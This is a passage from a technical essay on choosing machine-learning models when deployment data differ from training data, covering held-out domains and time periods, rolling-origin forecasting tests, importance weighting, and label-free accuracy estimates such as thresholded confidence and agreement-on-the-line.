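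| Method | Mean rank correlation on benchmarks left out |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Weighted loss on expert solutions (rBridge) | 0.33 |
| Best single score | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three scores | 0.78 |
| Weighted sum of all 80 scores | 0.81 |

The second row shows that measuring loss on task text does not always improve the ranking. The rBridge method measures it with more weight on tokens to which the expert model assigned high probability, and it ranked the models no better than loss on web pages. This seems to conflict with the good results for bits per byte in the coding study. However, Patel and colleagues compared finished reasoning models, which may solve a problem well but in different words from the expert, whereas Yu and colleagues compared base models and scored only an action that had passed the tests. Loss on task text may therefore be a better guide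 for base models than for finished ones.

Leaving out whole benchmarks also shows how much higher a score's correlation is on the benchmarks used to choose it. When Patel and colleagues picked the best single score using all six benchmarks, its correlation on them was 0.62, compared with 0.54 on benchmarks left out. For three scores, the figures were 0.88 and 0.78. Some of the drop comes from choosing with less data, since each choice used only 60% of the models. Still, a developer who reports the correlation on the tasks used for choosing should expect a similar drop on the next task.

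However, the final ranking covered all 18 models, including those whose results had helped to choose the score. The test is therefore stronger evidence about new tasks than about new models, and a developer who wants to rank unfamiliar candidates needs to hold out models as well.

A single score worked well for a different task, choosing training data. On the 25 text collections from *DataDecide*, one of the 80 scores correctly ordered more than 85% of pairs, using small models that took about 0.001% as much compute as the one-billion-parameter target. Matching that result with benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute. But the researchers picked this score after seeing how the others performed, so the figure is probably somewhat high. The best score for choosing data was also not the best for ranking reasoning models, so a developer can't reuse it for a new task without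 checking that it works there.

Patel and colleagues also used the scores from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo3-7B to forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute alone. The score-based forecasts had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, so their advantage came mostly from avoiding large errors. All of these forecasts were for a single training run.

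### Tuning to the benchmark

If a developer picks a validation set because it agrees with a benchmark, later decisions based on that set will be biased towards the benchmark. The harm depends on what the developer uses the set to decide. Choosing a learning rate carries little risk of overfitting to a few thousand questions, because it sets only one number. The risk is much greater when choosing millions of training documents, and the documents that most reduce loss on a benchmark may be the ones that contain its questions.

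The Alice AI Team took some precautions against this. It removed passages from its training text that overlapped with its school and university test questions. It also retrieved web pages that helped with its factual benchmark, and found that more than 60% of them were missing from its training text. It used those pages only to diagnose the problem and did not add them to the training text. It then improved its general method of collecting pages.

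A benchmark may also poorly represent what users need. The team based several of its tests on anonymized questions from users of its assistant, which brings the comparison closer to deployment than a public examination would. The safest plan for a developer with labelled deployment examples is to divide both the examples and the candidate models. With 1,500 examples and 12 candidates, the developer could choose the validation text using 500 examples and six candidates, then check how closely its ranking of the other six matches their ranking on another 500 examples. Six candidates give 15 pairs, and a random ranking would order 13 or more of them correctly only 2.8% of the time. The last 500 examples should stay unused until the developer has chosen the final model.

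## Holding out whole domains, sites and periods

The checks in the previous section need labelled examples from deployment. Many developers have none, but have labelled data from several other sources. For example, a company may have support tickets from four clients and want to use its model for a fifth. It can validate on fresh tickets from all four clients, or keep one client out of training and validate on it. Experiments have not consistently shown that keeping a client out leads to better model choices, even though it seems closer to the real task.

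### Three rules for choosing across domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, define three selection rules for a model that trains on several domains and then has to work on a new one:

- **Training-domain validation.** Set aside some examples from every training domain, pool them, and choose the candidate with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that the deployment data resemble the training data.
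- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each configuration, train one model per training domain, each time leaving that domain out, and score the model on the domain it has not seen. Choose the configuration with the highest average score and train it again on all the domains. This assumes that the training domains and the new one are draws from the same population, such as all the clients in one industry.
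- **Test-domain validation.** Choose the candidate with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the deployment domain.

With four clients and 20 configurations, training-domain validation takes 20 training runs, while leaving each client out in turn takes 80, plus one to train the chosen configuration on everything. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids the leave-one-out rule partly because of these extra runs. The rule also removes a large part of the training data when there are only two or three domains. It selects a configuration, not a saved checkpoint, because the final model comes from a new run.

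A developer without labels from deployment cannot use test-domain validation. Researchers use it as an upper reference, or "oracle", because the gap between its result and another rule's shows how much better selection might gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that with unlimited access to the test domain, one could train on it. They applied the oracle only to the final checkpoint of each of 20 configurations, so it is not a strict upper limit, and a rule without that restriction can outperform it.

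### What the 2020 benchmarks found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the rules on seven image datasets. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others, and repeated the study three times. The table shows accuracy on the held-out domains for ordinary training, which minimizes average error over all the training data.

| Dataset | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Test-domain (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
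| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

Training-domain validation beat leaving a domain out by 3.2 percentage points on average, and it had the higher average for all eight special training methods in the study. But most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour relates to the label differently in each domain. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so with one hidden for testing and another left out for validation, each model trains on a single domain.

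On real photographs, the oracle's largest advantage over training-domain validation was 5.5 points, on Terra Incognita, where the task is to recognize animals in pictures from wildlife cameras at new locations. On the other real datasets, its advantage was at most 1.4 points.

The WILDS benchmark, from the same year, supported the opposite conclusion. Koh and colleagues validated models on domains that were in neither the training set nor the test set. For wildlife photographs, they trained on images from 243 cameras, validated on images from 32 others and tested on images from another 48. They then compared this out-of-distribution validation set with one drawn from the training domains, using the same training data for both.

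| Task | Score | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on separate domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 65.8% | 70.3% |
| Wildlife, new cameras | F1 score | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Land use, later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 31.9% | 32.8% |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | Correlation | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Product reviews, new users | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 53.8% |
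| Code completion, new repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Choosing models on separate domains worked better in three cases and made no difference in the other three, which include both text tasks. Each of the three gains is between 1.4 and 1.8 standard errors, judging by the variation between repeated runs, so none is conclusive alone. In the tumour task, models chosen on a separate hospital also did worse on the training hospitals, scoring 93.2% on held-out parts of those hospitals' tissue slides, compared with 98.7% for models chosen on the training hospitals.

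The two benchmarks disagree partly because they tested different procedures. In WILDS, the developer scores the same model they will deploy, and can use the separate domains to decide when to stop training. A developer who leaves domains out in turn scores models trained on less data and a different mix of domains than the final model, so the configuration that works best for them may not be the best for the final model. But the WILDS comparison doesn't account for what the model could have learned by training on the validation domains. A developer with 300 cameras can spare 32 for validation, but one with three hospitals loses a third of them by setting one aside.

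### Newer tests of the same question

Both benchmarks used image and text models that are small by current standards. Later studies have revisited the question, though still with small models. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) looked for a leave-one-out rule that would beat training-domain validation, then tested it on datasets that had not been used to design it.

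The first attempt scored each configuration by averaging its mean accuracy over the left-out domains and its accuracy on the worst of them. On product reviews, where the domains were books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, choosing configurations by this score lowered accuracy on the hidden category by 0.34 points compared with training-domain validation (95% interval −0.65 to −0.05). On the PACS images, the change was −0.12 points (interval −1.03 to 0.83).

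Zaveri then trained 64 configurations for each task in two other image collections and used the results to design a second rule. It keeps the 16 configurations with the best training-domain validation scores and, among these, picks the one with the highest

$$\text{mean accuracy} - \text{standard deviation}$$

over the left-out domains. A configuration that scores 80%, 70% and 60% on three domains gets 70 − 8.2 = 61.8, so it loses to one that scores 66% on all three. The rule therefore favours steady performance over a high average.

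Zaveri fixed this rule before running it on two new collections with 14 hidden domains in total. The rule gained 0.10 points over training-domain validation, with an interval from −0.69 to 0.96, and did better on five domains and worse on nine. In all 14 cases the chosen configuration had a better score on the left-out training domains than the one it replaced, but steadiness across the known domains didn't carry over to the new one.

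The eight tasks used to design the rule also show why a good ranking can still lead to a poor choice. On four of them, mean accuracy over left-out domains had a rank correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on the hidden domain, compared with 0.94 for training-domain validation. On the other four, its correlation was lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.81. Over all eight tasks, choosing by left-out domains had an average regret of 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 for training-domain validation. Both measures separated out the bad configurations, but they differed in how well they ordered the few best ones.

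Zaveri suggests several causes without separating their effects. The known domains may differ from each other in other ways than the new one does, the inner models train on one fewer domain, and a score that depends on the worst domain or on the spread across domains is sensitive to noise. Noise certainly played a part, because when Zaveri retrained the chosen models with five random seeds, the sign of the difference changed with the seed in 11 of the 14 comparisons.

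Two other recent studies add some support for training-domain validation. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests models on new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a shape and a colour that each appeared in training but never together. Validating on familiar combinations usually led to better choices than validating on a held-out combination, but the chosen models still fell 9.26% short of the best accuracy reached during training. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports an experiment with coloured digits in which choosing models by accuracy on a held-out domain missed some that did better on the test domain.

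Holding out domains could still be useful, since Zaveri's interval includes a gain of almost a point and the study covers only one small image network with short training runs. But a developer can't assume that the rule that looks more like deployment will select the better model.

### A shortcut that holds in every training domain

Neither rule works if all the training domains share the same misleading pattern. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that applies these rules to time series, includes a dataset built to show this. Each series is the sum of a slow wave and a fast wave, each with two versions, and the model has to assign the series to one of two classes. The fast wave's version matches the class 75% of the time in every domain, while the slow wave's version matches it 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain.

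We can compare a model that looks only at the slow wave with one that looks only at the fast wave:

| | Slow-wave model | Fast-wave model |
|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Training domain 2 | 90% | 75% |
| Average over training domains | 85% | 75% |
| Test domain | 10% | 75% |

Training-domain validation picks the slow-wave model, with a regret of 65 percentage points. Leaving a domain out gives the same result. A slow-wave model scores 90% on domain 2 when trained on domain 1, and 80% on domain 1 when trained on domain 2, so the average is again 85%.

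The experiments matched this calculation. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained networks with nine methods, and the networks they chose by training-domain validation scored between 9.2% and 10.4% on the test domain. When they chose by test-domain validation instead, a method that penalizes differences in loss between domains reached 63.7%, so its search had produced a much better model that training-domain validation had not selected. Ordinary training reached only 12.1% even with test-domain validation, so its search had produced no good model to select.

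A training domain where the shortcut is weaker would have helped. Suppose a third domain of the same size has a slow wave that matches the class 40% of the time. The slow-wave model's average falls to 70%, and training-domain validation now selects the fast-wave model. If the slow wave matches 60% of the time instead, the slow-wave model still has the higher average, 76.7%, but its worst score is 60%, so a developer who compares the worst domains would correctly choose the fast-wave model. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) used a similar idea in some experiments, with a validation set where the shortcut's strength was between its training and testing levels. Building such a set requires some idea of what the shortcut might be.

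The accuracy gap was much smaller on real recordings. *WOODS* includes five real classification tasks, such as recognizing sleep stages from brain signals measured with a new machine. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 66.4% when the researchers chose checkpoints by training-domain validation and 68.3% when they chose among the same kind of checkpoints by test-domain accuracy. The largest gap was 4.8 points, for sign language from new signers. The method that did best on the artificial waves averaged only 59.6% on these tasks, so the artificial case alone is a poor basis for choosing a training method. *HAROOD* (2025) reports that most studies of activity recognition from motion sensors still use training-domain validation.

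### Training on the past and testing on the future

Periods of time can also serve as domains. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data. A news classifier trained on headlines up to 2015 had 79.4% accuracy on held-out headlines from the training years and 70.4% on later ones. For a model that predicted a scientific paper's category from its title, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 45.9%.

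The researchers chose all settings on held-out examples from the training years, so their results show how much such validation can overstate later accuracy, but not whether it picks the wrong candidate. If accuracy drops equally for every candidate, their ranking stays the same.

Validation within the training years is a poor way to decide how much weight to give recent data. Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training on all past data with updating a model one period at a time, which gives the latest periods more influence. Updating raised accuracy on later paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, but lowered it on later satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. Doing well on old data that will not return raises a model's score on a validation set that mixes all the training years. Holding out the most recent year for validation tests both approaches on data from after the training period, as they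 will be used.

One held-out year may be unusual, however. On photographs from school yearbooks, models trained on pictures from before 1970 did better on the early 1990s than on the early 1980s, so accuracy didn't simply decline with time. *Wild-Time* therefore includes a second test that repeats the split. If $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy in period $j$ of a model whose training ended with period $i$, the test averages it over the next $K$ periods and over all $T$ end points:

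$$\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_{i,j}$$

### Rolling-origin tests for forecasters

Forecasters use the same idea, which they call rolling-origin testing. The origin is the moment when the model makes a forecast. The developer picks an origin in the past, gives each candidate only the data available then, and scores its forecast against what happened. The developer then moves the origin forward and repeats the procedure.

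Suppose a shop forecasts its daily sales for the next 28 days, and final sales figures arrive seven days late. Three rounds of the test in 2026 would use these dates:

| Forecast made at the end of | Latest sales figures available | Last day of history in a training example | Days to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 24 March | 24 February | 1–28 April |
| 30 April | 23 April | 26 March | 1–28 May |
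| 31 May | 24 May | 26 April | 1–28 June |

The dates in the third column prevent leakage, meaning the use of information from the test period in training. Each training example consists of a history and the 28 days that follow it. If the history ends on 15 March, the outcome runs from 16 March to 12 April, so the training data includes the correct answers for the first 12 days of the April test. A developer can easily make this mistake by splitting examples into training and test sets by the date the history ends. The gap between the last training history and the last available figure has to be at least as long as the forecast, here 28 days. The seven-day delay is added to that gap, because a test that used sales figures from 31 March would rely on data the shop didn't yet have.

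If the shop uses a pretrained forecaster without further training, there are no training examples to separate, but the delay still applies. The forecaster's pretraining data should also end before the first origin, or contamination may inflate its measured accuracy.

The shop would choose the candidate with the lowest average error over the three rounds, then estimate its error on July, which played no part in the choice. Looking at each round separately is also useful. A candidate with errors of 8, 9 and 22 has the same average as one with errors of 13 each time, but it is better in two months out of three and much worse in the other. More origins help, although forecasts made a day apart share most of their outcomes and add little new evidence. The origins should also cover every kind of day the model will be used on, since a ranking can change between weekdays and weekends, as it did in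 one of the traffic datasets.

A rolling test is the closest a developer can get to labelled deployment data before deployment begins, but it includes only changes that have already happened. A rolling test of electricity forecasts for Boston that ended in February 2020 would have included winters, holidays and heatwaves, but nothing like the flat demand of the lockdown a month later. Five years of monthly origins give 60 test rounds but perhaps only one or two lasting regime changes. The errors in the rounds just after those changes are the only direct evidence of how the candidate models perform after a regime change, and one or two are too few to rank the models reliably.

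### Quick screens for a long list of forecasters

Testing dozens of forecasters on many origins takes time, so some researchers look for a cheap way to shorten the list. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator for Time Series Forecasting*, use a number that depends only on the series. A Fourier transform writes the series as a sum of regular waves with $K$ different frequencies. If $p_k$ is the share of the series' power in wave $k$, its spectral predictability is

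$$\Omega = 1 + \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

With four frequencies, $\Omega$ is 1 if a single wave has all the power, 0.5 if two waves share it equally and 0 if all four do. A series with a strong daily cycle therefore has a high value, and random noise has a low one.

Wang and colleagues compared $\Omega$ with the published results of 51 models on 28 datasets. Where $\Omega$ was above 0.5, pretrained forecasters used without further training had errors 20% to 60% lower than those of classical methods and of networks trained on each dataset. Where it was below 0.4, the pretrained forecasters had no clear advantage, so Wang and colleagues suggest trying simpler models first.

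These thresholds are rough. On one dataset with an $\Omega$ of 0.66, classical methods beat the pretrained forecasters by nearly 50%. Across all the datasets, the rank correlation between $\Omega$ and the pretrained models' advantage over classical methods had a magnitude of only about 0.23. The researchers derived the thresholds from the same 28 datasets and did not test them on new ones. They also warn that $\Omega$ is unreliable for series with fewer than about 1,000 values, series driven by outside events and series whose behaviour changes over time. The last warning matters most here, because $\Omega$ measures the past cycle and can't be used to predict a shift that breaks it.

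Spectral predictability helps to choose a type of model, but not to choose between pretrained forecasters. *SwiftTS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose between them. The network learns from records of how eight pretrained forecasters performed on various datasets after fine-tuning. For a new dataset, it takes samples of the series and a description of each forecaster, including its size, its design, the kind of data it was pretrained on and its output when the input is random noise. It then predicts a ranking for the required forecast length, without running the forecasters on the new data. Zhang and colleagues report that, across 14 datasets, its rankings were better than those from earlier selection methods.

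A learned ranking like this depends on the new series resembling some of the earlier ones, which a developer facing a shift can't take for granted. Wang and colleagues describe their measure as a first filter before validation, which is a sensible use for the learned ranking too. Keeping at least one simple method on the shortlist is safest, whatever the filter's results, because a simple method takes almost no time to test.

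### Choosing what to hold out

No rule that uses only the training domains can pick the best candidate for every possible deployment. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, which proposes a rule based on calibration in the training domains, gives a short proof. If two checkpoints give different answers on some input, a deployment could consist of only that input. Either answer could be correct there, and the training domains don't determine which. Any useful split therefore relies on an assumption about how deployment will differ from the training data, and the held-out data should differ in the same way.

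| Expected difference in deployment | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| New clients, hospitals or code repositories | All the data from some of them |
| The same clients at a later date | The latest period, after a gap |
| New clients at a later date | Some clients and the latest period, with the test on those clients in that period |
| The same groups in different proportions | Some examples from every group, with a separate score for each |

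Koh and colleagues recommend asking what changes in the application. A hospital model usually has to work in hospitals that supplied no data, because collecting medical records is expensive. A filter for toxic comments has to handle comments about groups of people who already appear in the training data, but too rarely, so leaving a whole group out would test a shift the filter doesn't face. They also warn against splits that would not occur in practice, such as training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and testing it at night.

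Related examples should stay on the same side of the split. Wildlife cameras take several pictures in a burst, and Koh and colleagues put each burst entirely in one set. *AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps all of a patient's recordings together because recordings from one patient resemble each other. In the support-ticket example, a random split would put the same client's product names and standard phrases in both sets. A model that had memorized them would score higher than it would on a new client's tickets.

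The number of held-out domains matters more than the number of examples in them. The WILDS tumour validation set has 34,904 image patches, all from one hospital, so it is a single example of what a new hospital might be like. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) notes that results can depend heavily on which domain is left out. A developer with many domains can set aside a fixed group of ten or more and compare the candidates on each. With only four or five, it is better to leave each one out in turn and check whether the same candidate performs best each time.

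If the best model differs from one held-out domain to the next, the held-out scores are a weak reason to overrule training-domain validation. In Zaveri's test, replacements ranked second to eighth on training-domain validation did better than the original choice in five of eight cases, while those ranked ninth to sixteenth did worse in all six. Zaveri noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs a new test. It suggests using held-out domains to decide between candidates that are already near the top on training-domain validation.

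## Choosing with unlabelled data from deployment

Held-out domains only imitate deployment, but a developer often also has some real deployment inputs without the correct answers. In the support-ticket example, the fifth client might provide 5,000 tickets that nobody has sorted. The developer can't measure accuracy on them, but can use them to reweight the validation examples, check how confident each candidate is, or count how often the candidates agree.

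These methods are for tasks where a person has to supply the correct answers, such as sorting tickets or answering questions. A developer who only wants a language model's loss on deployment text can measure it directly.

### Weighting the validation examples

Let $p_S(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the training distribution and $p_T(x)$ its probability in deployment. Write $\ell(x)$ for a model's expected loss on that input. If the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in both places, so is $\ell(x)$, and we can rewrite the deployment loss as an average over the training distribution:

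$$\sum_x p_T(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_S(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

The developer therefore multiplies the loss on each of $n$ validation examples by its weight and averages the results:

$$L_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell_i$$

This method is called importance weighting. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) cites Shimodaira (2000) as a classical source for it, and Sugiyama and colleagues applied it to cross-validation in 2007.

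In the earlier two-group example, group 1 made up 95% of the training data and 40% of the deployment data, so its weight is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Group 2's weight is 0.60/0.05 = 12. Model A's weighted loss is 0.95 × 0.42 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 12 × 3.00 = 2.20, and model B's is 1.40. These are the true deployment losses, so the developer would now choose B instead of A, which had the lower ordinary validation loss.

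In practice, the group shares are unknown. A common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to distinguish validation inputs from deployment inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input probability $g$ of coming from deployment, the input's weight is $g/(1-g)$. An accurate classifier would give inputs in group 2 a probability of 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05) = 0.923, which again makes the weight 12.

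### How many examples remain

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. If the losses have the same variance whatever their weights, the weighted average is as precise as an ordinary average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

examples, the effective sample size. Take 1,000 validation examples from the two groups, 950 with a weight of 0.42 and 50 with a weight of 12. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 7,368, so the effective sample size is about 136. Most of the precision has gone because 50 examples now determine 60% of the estimate.

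If the difference between two candidates' losses has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, the average difference over 1,000 examples has a standard error of 0.03 without weights and 0.09 with these weights. A standard error of 0.09 is small enough to detect the gap of 0.80 between A and B, but not a gap of 0.05.

The loss of precision can be much worse with text. If the new client's tickets all mention its own products, a classifier can recognize nearly all of the tickets. Most validation tickets then get weights near zero, and the choice of model may depend on a handful that look like the new client's. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate less noisy but moves it closer to the ordinary validation loss.

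Ulichney and Coston reduce the problem by adding a second model, $\mu(x)$, which predicts the candidate's loss from the input. When every validation example has a label, their estimate becomes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mu(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\left(\ell_i - \mu(x_i)\right)$$

The first sum runs over $m$ deployment inputs and the second over the validation examples. If $\mu$ predicts the loss well, the large weights multiply only its small errors. Mistakes in either $\mu$ or the weights do little harm as long as the other is accurate.

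The researchers tested this on intensive-care records from several American hospitals. They simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error of a model trained at one hospital and used at another. The combined estimate had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the training hospital's, while weighting alone was clearly biased. However, they estimated the error of one fixed model at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method ranks candidate models.

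### What weights cannot correct

Importance weighting requires $p(y \mid x)$ to stay the same. Suppose the right answers for group 2 change in deployment, so that B's loss there rises from 1.60 to 4.00 while A's stays at 3.00. The weighted losses are still 2.20 for A and 1.40 for B, because they are computed from the old labels. B's real deployment loss is 0.40 × 1.10 + 0.60 × 4.00 = 2.84, so the developer would wrongly choose B. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every estimator became more biased as the relation between inputs and outcomes changed.

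Every kind of deployment input also has to occur in the validation data. If 30% of the new client's tickets concern a product that no earlier client sold, the validation data has no labelled tickets about that product to weight up. A developer can look for such gaps by reading the inputs that the classifier identifies as deployment data with near certainty.

Cases with labels may also differ from those without. A hospital has a blood result only for patients whose doctor ordered the test, and those patients tend to be unusual. Ulichney and Coston correct for this by dividing each weight by the probability that a patient of that kind gets the test, so if 20% of such patients are tested, each tested patient counts five times as much. This works only if, among patients with the same recorded features, the decision to test was independent of the outcome. They point out that a developer can't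 check from the data whether this holds or whether $p(y \mid x)$ has changed.

### The same inputs can support opposite choices

The missing information can reverse a choice even when the developer knows the deployment inputs exactly. Suppose half the messages in a validation set are complaints, and 80% of the complaints and 20% of the other messages are long. One model labels long messages as complaints and short ones as something else. Another labels every message a complaint. In deployment, 74% of messages are long.

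| Explanation for the longer messages | Model that uses length | Model that always answers "complaint" |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of both lengths mean what they did before (covariate shift) | 80% | 64.4% |
| Complaints have risen to 90% of messages (label shift) | 80% | 90% |

Both explanations predict exactly 74% long messages, so the developer could not learn which model is better from any number of unlabelled messages. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without restrictions on the classifier, its deployment accuracy can be calculated from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs only if the assumptions about the shift determine $p(y \mid x)$ in deployment. Every method in this section therefore relies on an assumption of this kind, even if its formula doesn't show one.

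### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, over the deployment inputs. If the average is 0.79, the estimated accuracy is 79%. This estimate is reliable only if the model is calibrated on those inputs, so that answers given with 79% confidence are right 79% of the time. Developers can use validation data to correct overconfidence, but the correction may not hold after a shift.

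Garg and colleagues propose a different estimate, average thresholded confidence, which has three steps:

1. Record the model's confidence on each validation example.
2. Find the threshold that leaves a share of examples below it equal to the model's validation error.
3. Count the share of deployment inputs above the threshold. That share is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten validation examples right, with these confidences:

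- Validation: 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.70, 0.60
- Deployment: 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55

With a threshold of 0.75, two validation examples fall below it, which equals the number of validation errors. The method matches only these totals, so the two wrong answers needn't be the two with the lowest confidence. Six of the ten deployment inputs are above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Averaging the model's confidence over the same ten inputs gives an estimate of 79%.

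The threshold adjusts to each candidate. If further training makes a model more confident about every input without changing their order by confidence, the threshold rises too, and the estimate stays the same. Average confidence would rise, however, so choosing by it would favour the more overconfident checkpoint.

Garg and colleagues calibrated image and text classifiers on validation data, then compared the methods on them. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The importance weights here depend only on the classifier's confidence.

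| Deployment data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews from new users (text) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments about particular groups (text) | 10.8 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Satellite images from later years | 4.3 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| New collections of ImageNet photographs | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 11.1 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
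| Living things, new subtypes | 27.0 | 26.1 | 11.4 |

The learned threshold did best in every row, but it was still off by 11 points when the photographs showed subtypes missing from training. A model can give a wrong answer about an unfamiliar animal as much confidence as a right answer about a familiar one. The researchers also analyse a simpler case, in which a classifier uses one reliable feature and one shortcut. The estimate is right if only the shortcut changes, but too high if the reliable feature becomes less clear-cut in the deployment examples.

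Both text results come from DistilBERT, a small language model that was already old by 2022. Confidence is also harder to define for longer answers. In extractive question answering, for example, a model picks where the answer starts and ends in a passage, and the usual score gives partial credit for overlapping words.

### Estimates off by three points and candidates one point apart

Estimating how much accuracy a model will lose is easier than choosing between two good models. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the errors in two candidates' estimates, then

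$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + e_A - e_B$$

Suppose each estimate is off by three points on average, with independent, normally distributed errors. A developer comparing two candidates whose true accuracies differ by one point would pick the better one only about 57% of the time. This rises to about 83% if the true accuracies differ by five points.

Errors that both candidates share cancel out. If a shift makes every estimate three points too high, the order doesn't change. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the developer would choose correctly about 72% of the time when the gap is one point. Checkpoints of one run may well share most of their errors, but we can't tell from the table above whether they do, because Garg and colleagues kept the model fixed in their main experiments and varied the deployment data. A fair test for model selection would keep the deployment data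 fixed and report regret over many candidates.

### Accuracy on the line

Another approach looks for a regular relation between accuracy before and after a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets the points lay close to a line of the form

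$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_S) + b$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For 162 models that classify satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.984$). Changing the settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line, not off it.

If $a$ is positive and every candidate lies on the line, the candidate with the highest validation accuracy is also the best in deployment. Even when the fit is nearly perfect, small departures from the line can change the order of the best few candidates, as with pretraining loss. Suppose the deployment accuracies of a large group of models centre on 80%, with about two thirds between 63% and 91%, and $R^2$ is 0.99. Models with the same validation accuracy would still be about 1.4 percentage points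 above or below the line.

The line relating validation accuracy to deployment accuracy also differs between some candidates. On wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. A developer comparing one of each can't assume that the network with higher validation accuracy will be more accurate in deployment.

For tumour images from several hospitals, plotting models' accuracy at a new hospital against their accuracy at the training hospitals gave no useful line. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Drawing this plot requires labelled deployment data, so a developer without labels can't tell from accuracy alone whether their own models would follow a line.

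### Agreement in place of accuracy

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to draw a similar plot without labels. Two models agree on an input when they give the same answer, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Models that make more mistakes usually disagree more, provided they don't all make the same ones.

Agreement alone is a poor estimate of accuracy. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, using it that way was off by 17.9 points on product reviews. Baek and colleagues instead looked at how agreement changes between familiar and shifted data:

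1. Run every candidate on the validation inputs and the deployment inputs.
2. For each pair of candidates, calculate the share of inputs on which they agree in each set.
3. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to these shares and fit a line through the pairs.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, treat this as evidence that accuracy follows a line too, with about the same $a$ and $b$.

Suppose the fitted line has $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.18$, so that two models that agree on 90% of validation inputs agree on about 80% of deployment inputs. A model with 85% validation accuracy would then have an estimated deployment accuracy of 74%, and one with 88% would have 78%.

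The next table shows how well agreement indicated whether accuracy followed a line. The last column is the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version of the estimate.

| Deployment data | $R^2$ for accuracy | $R^2$ for agreement | Error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a new version of a photograph test | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| ImageNetV2, another new version | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
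| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |
| Tumour images | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |

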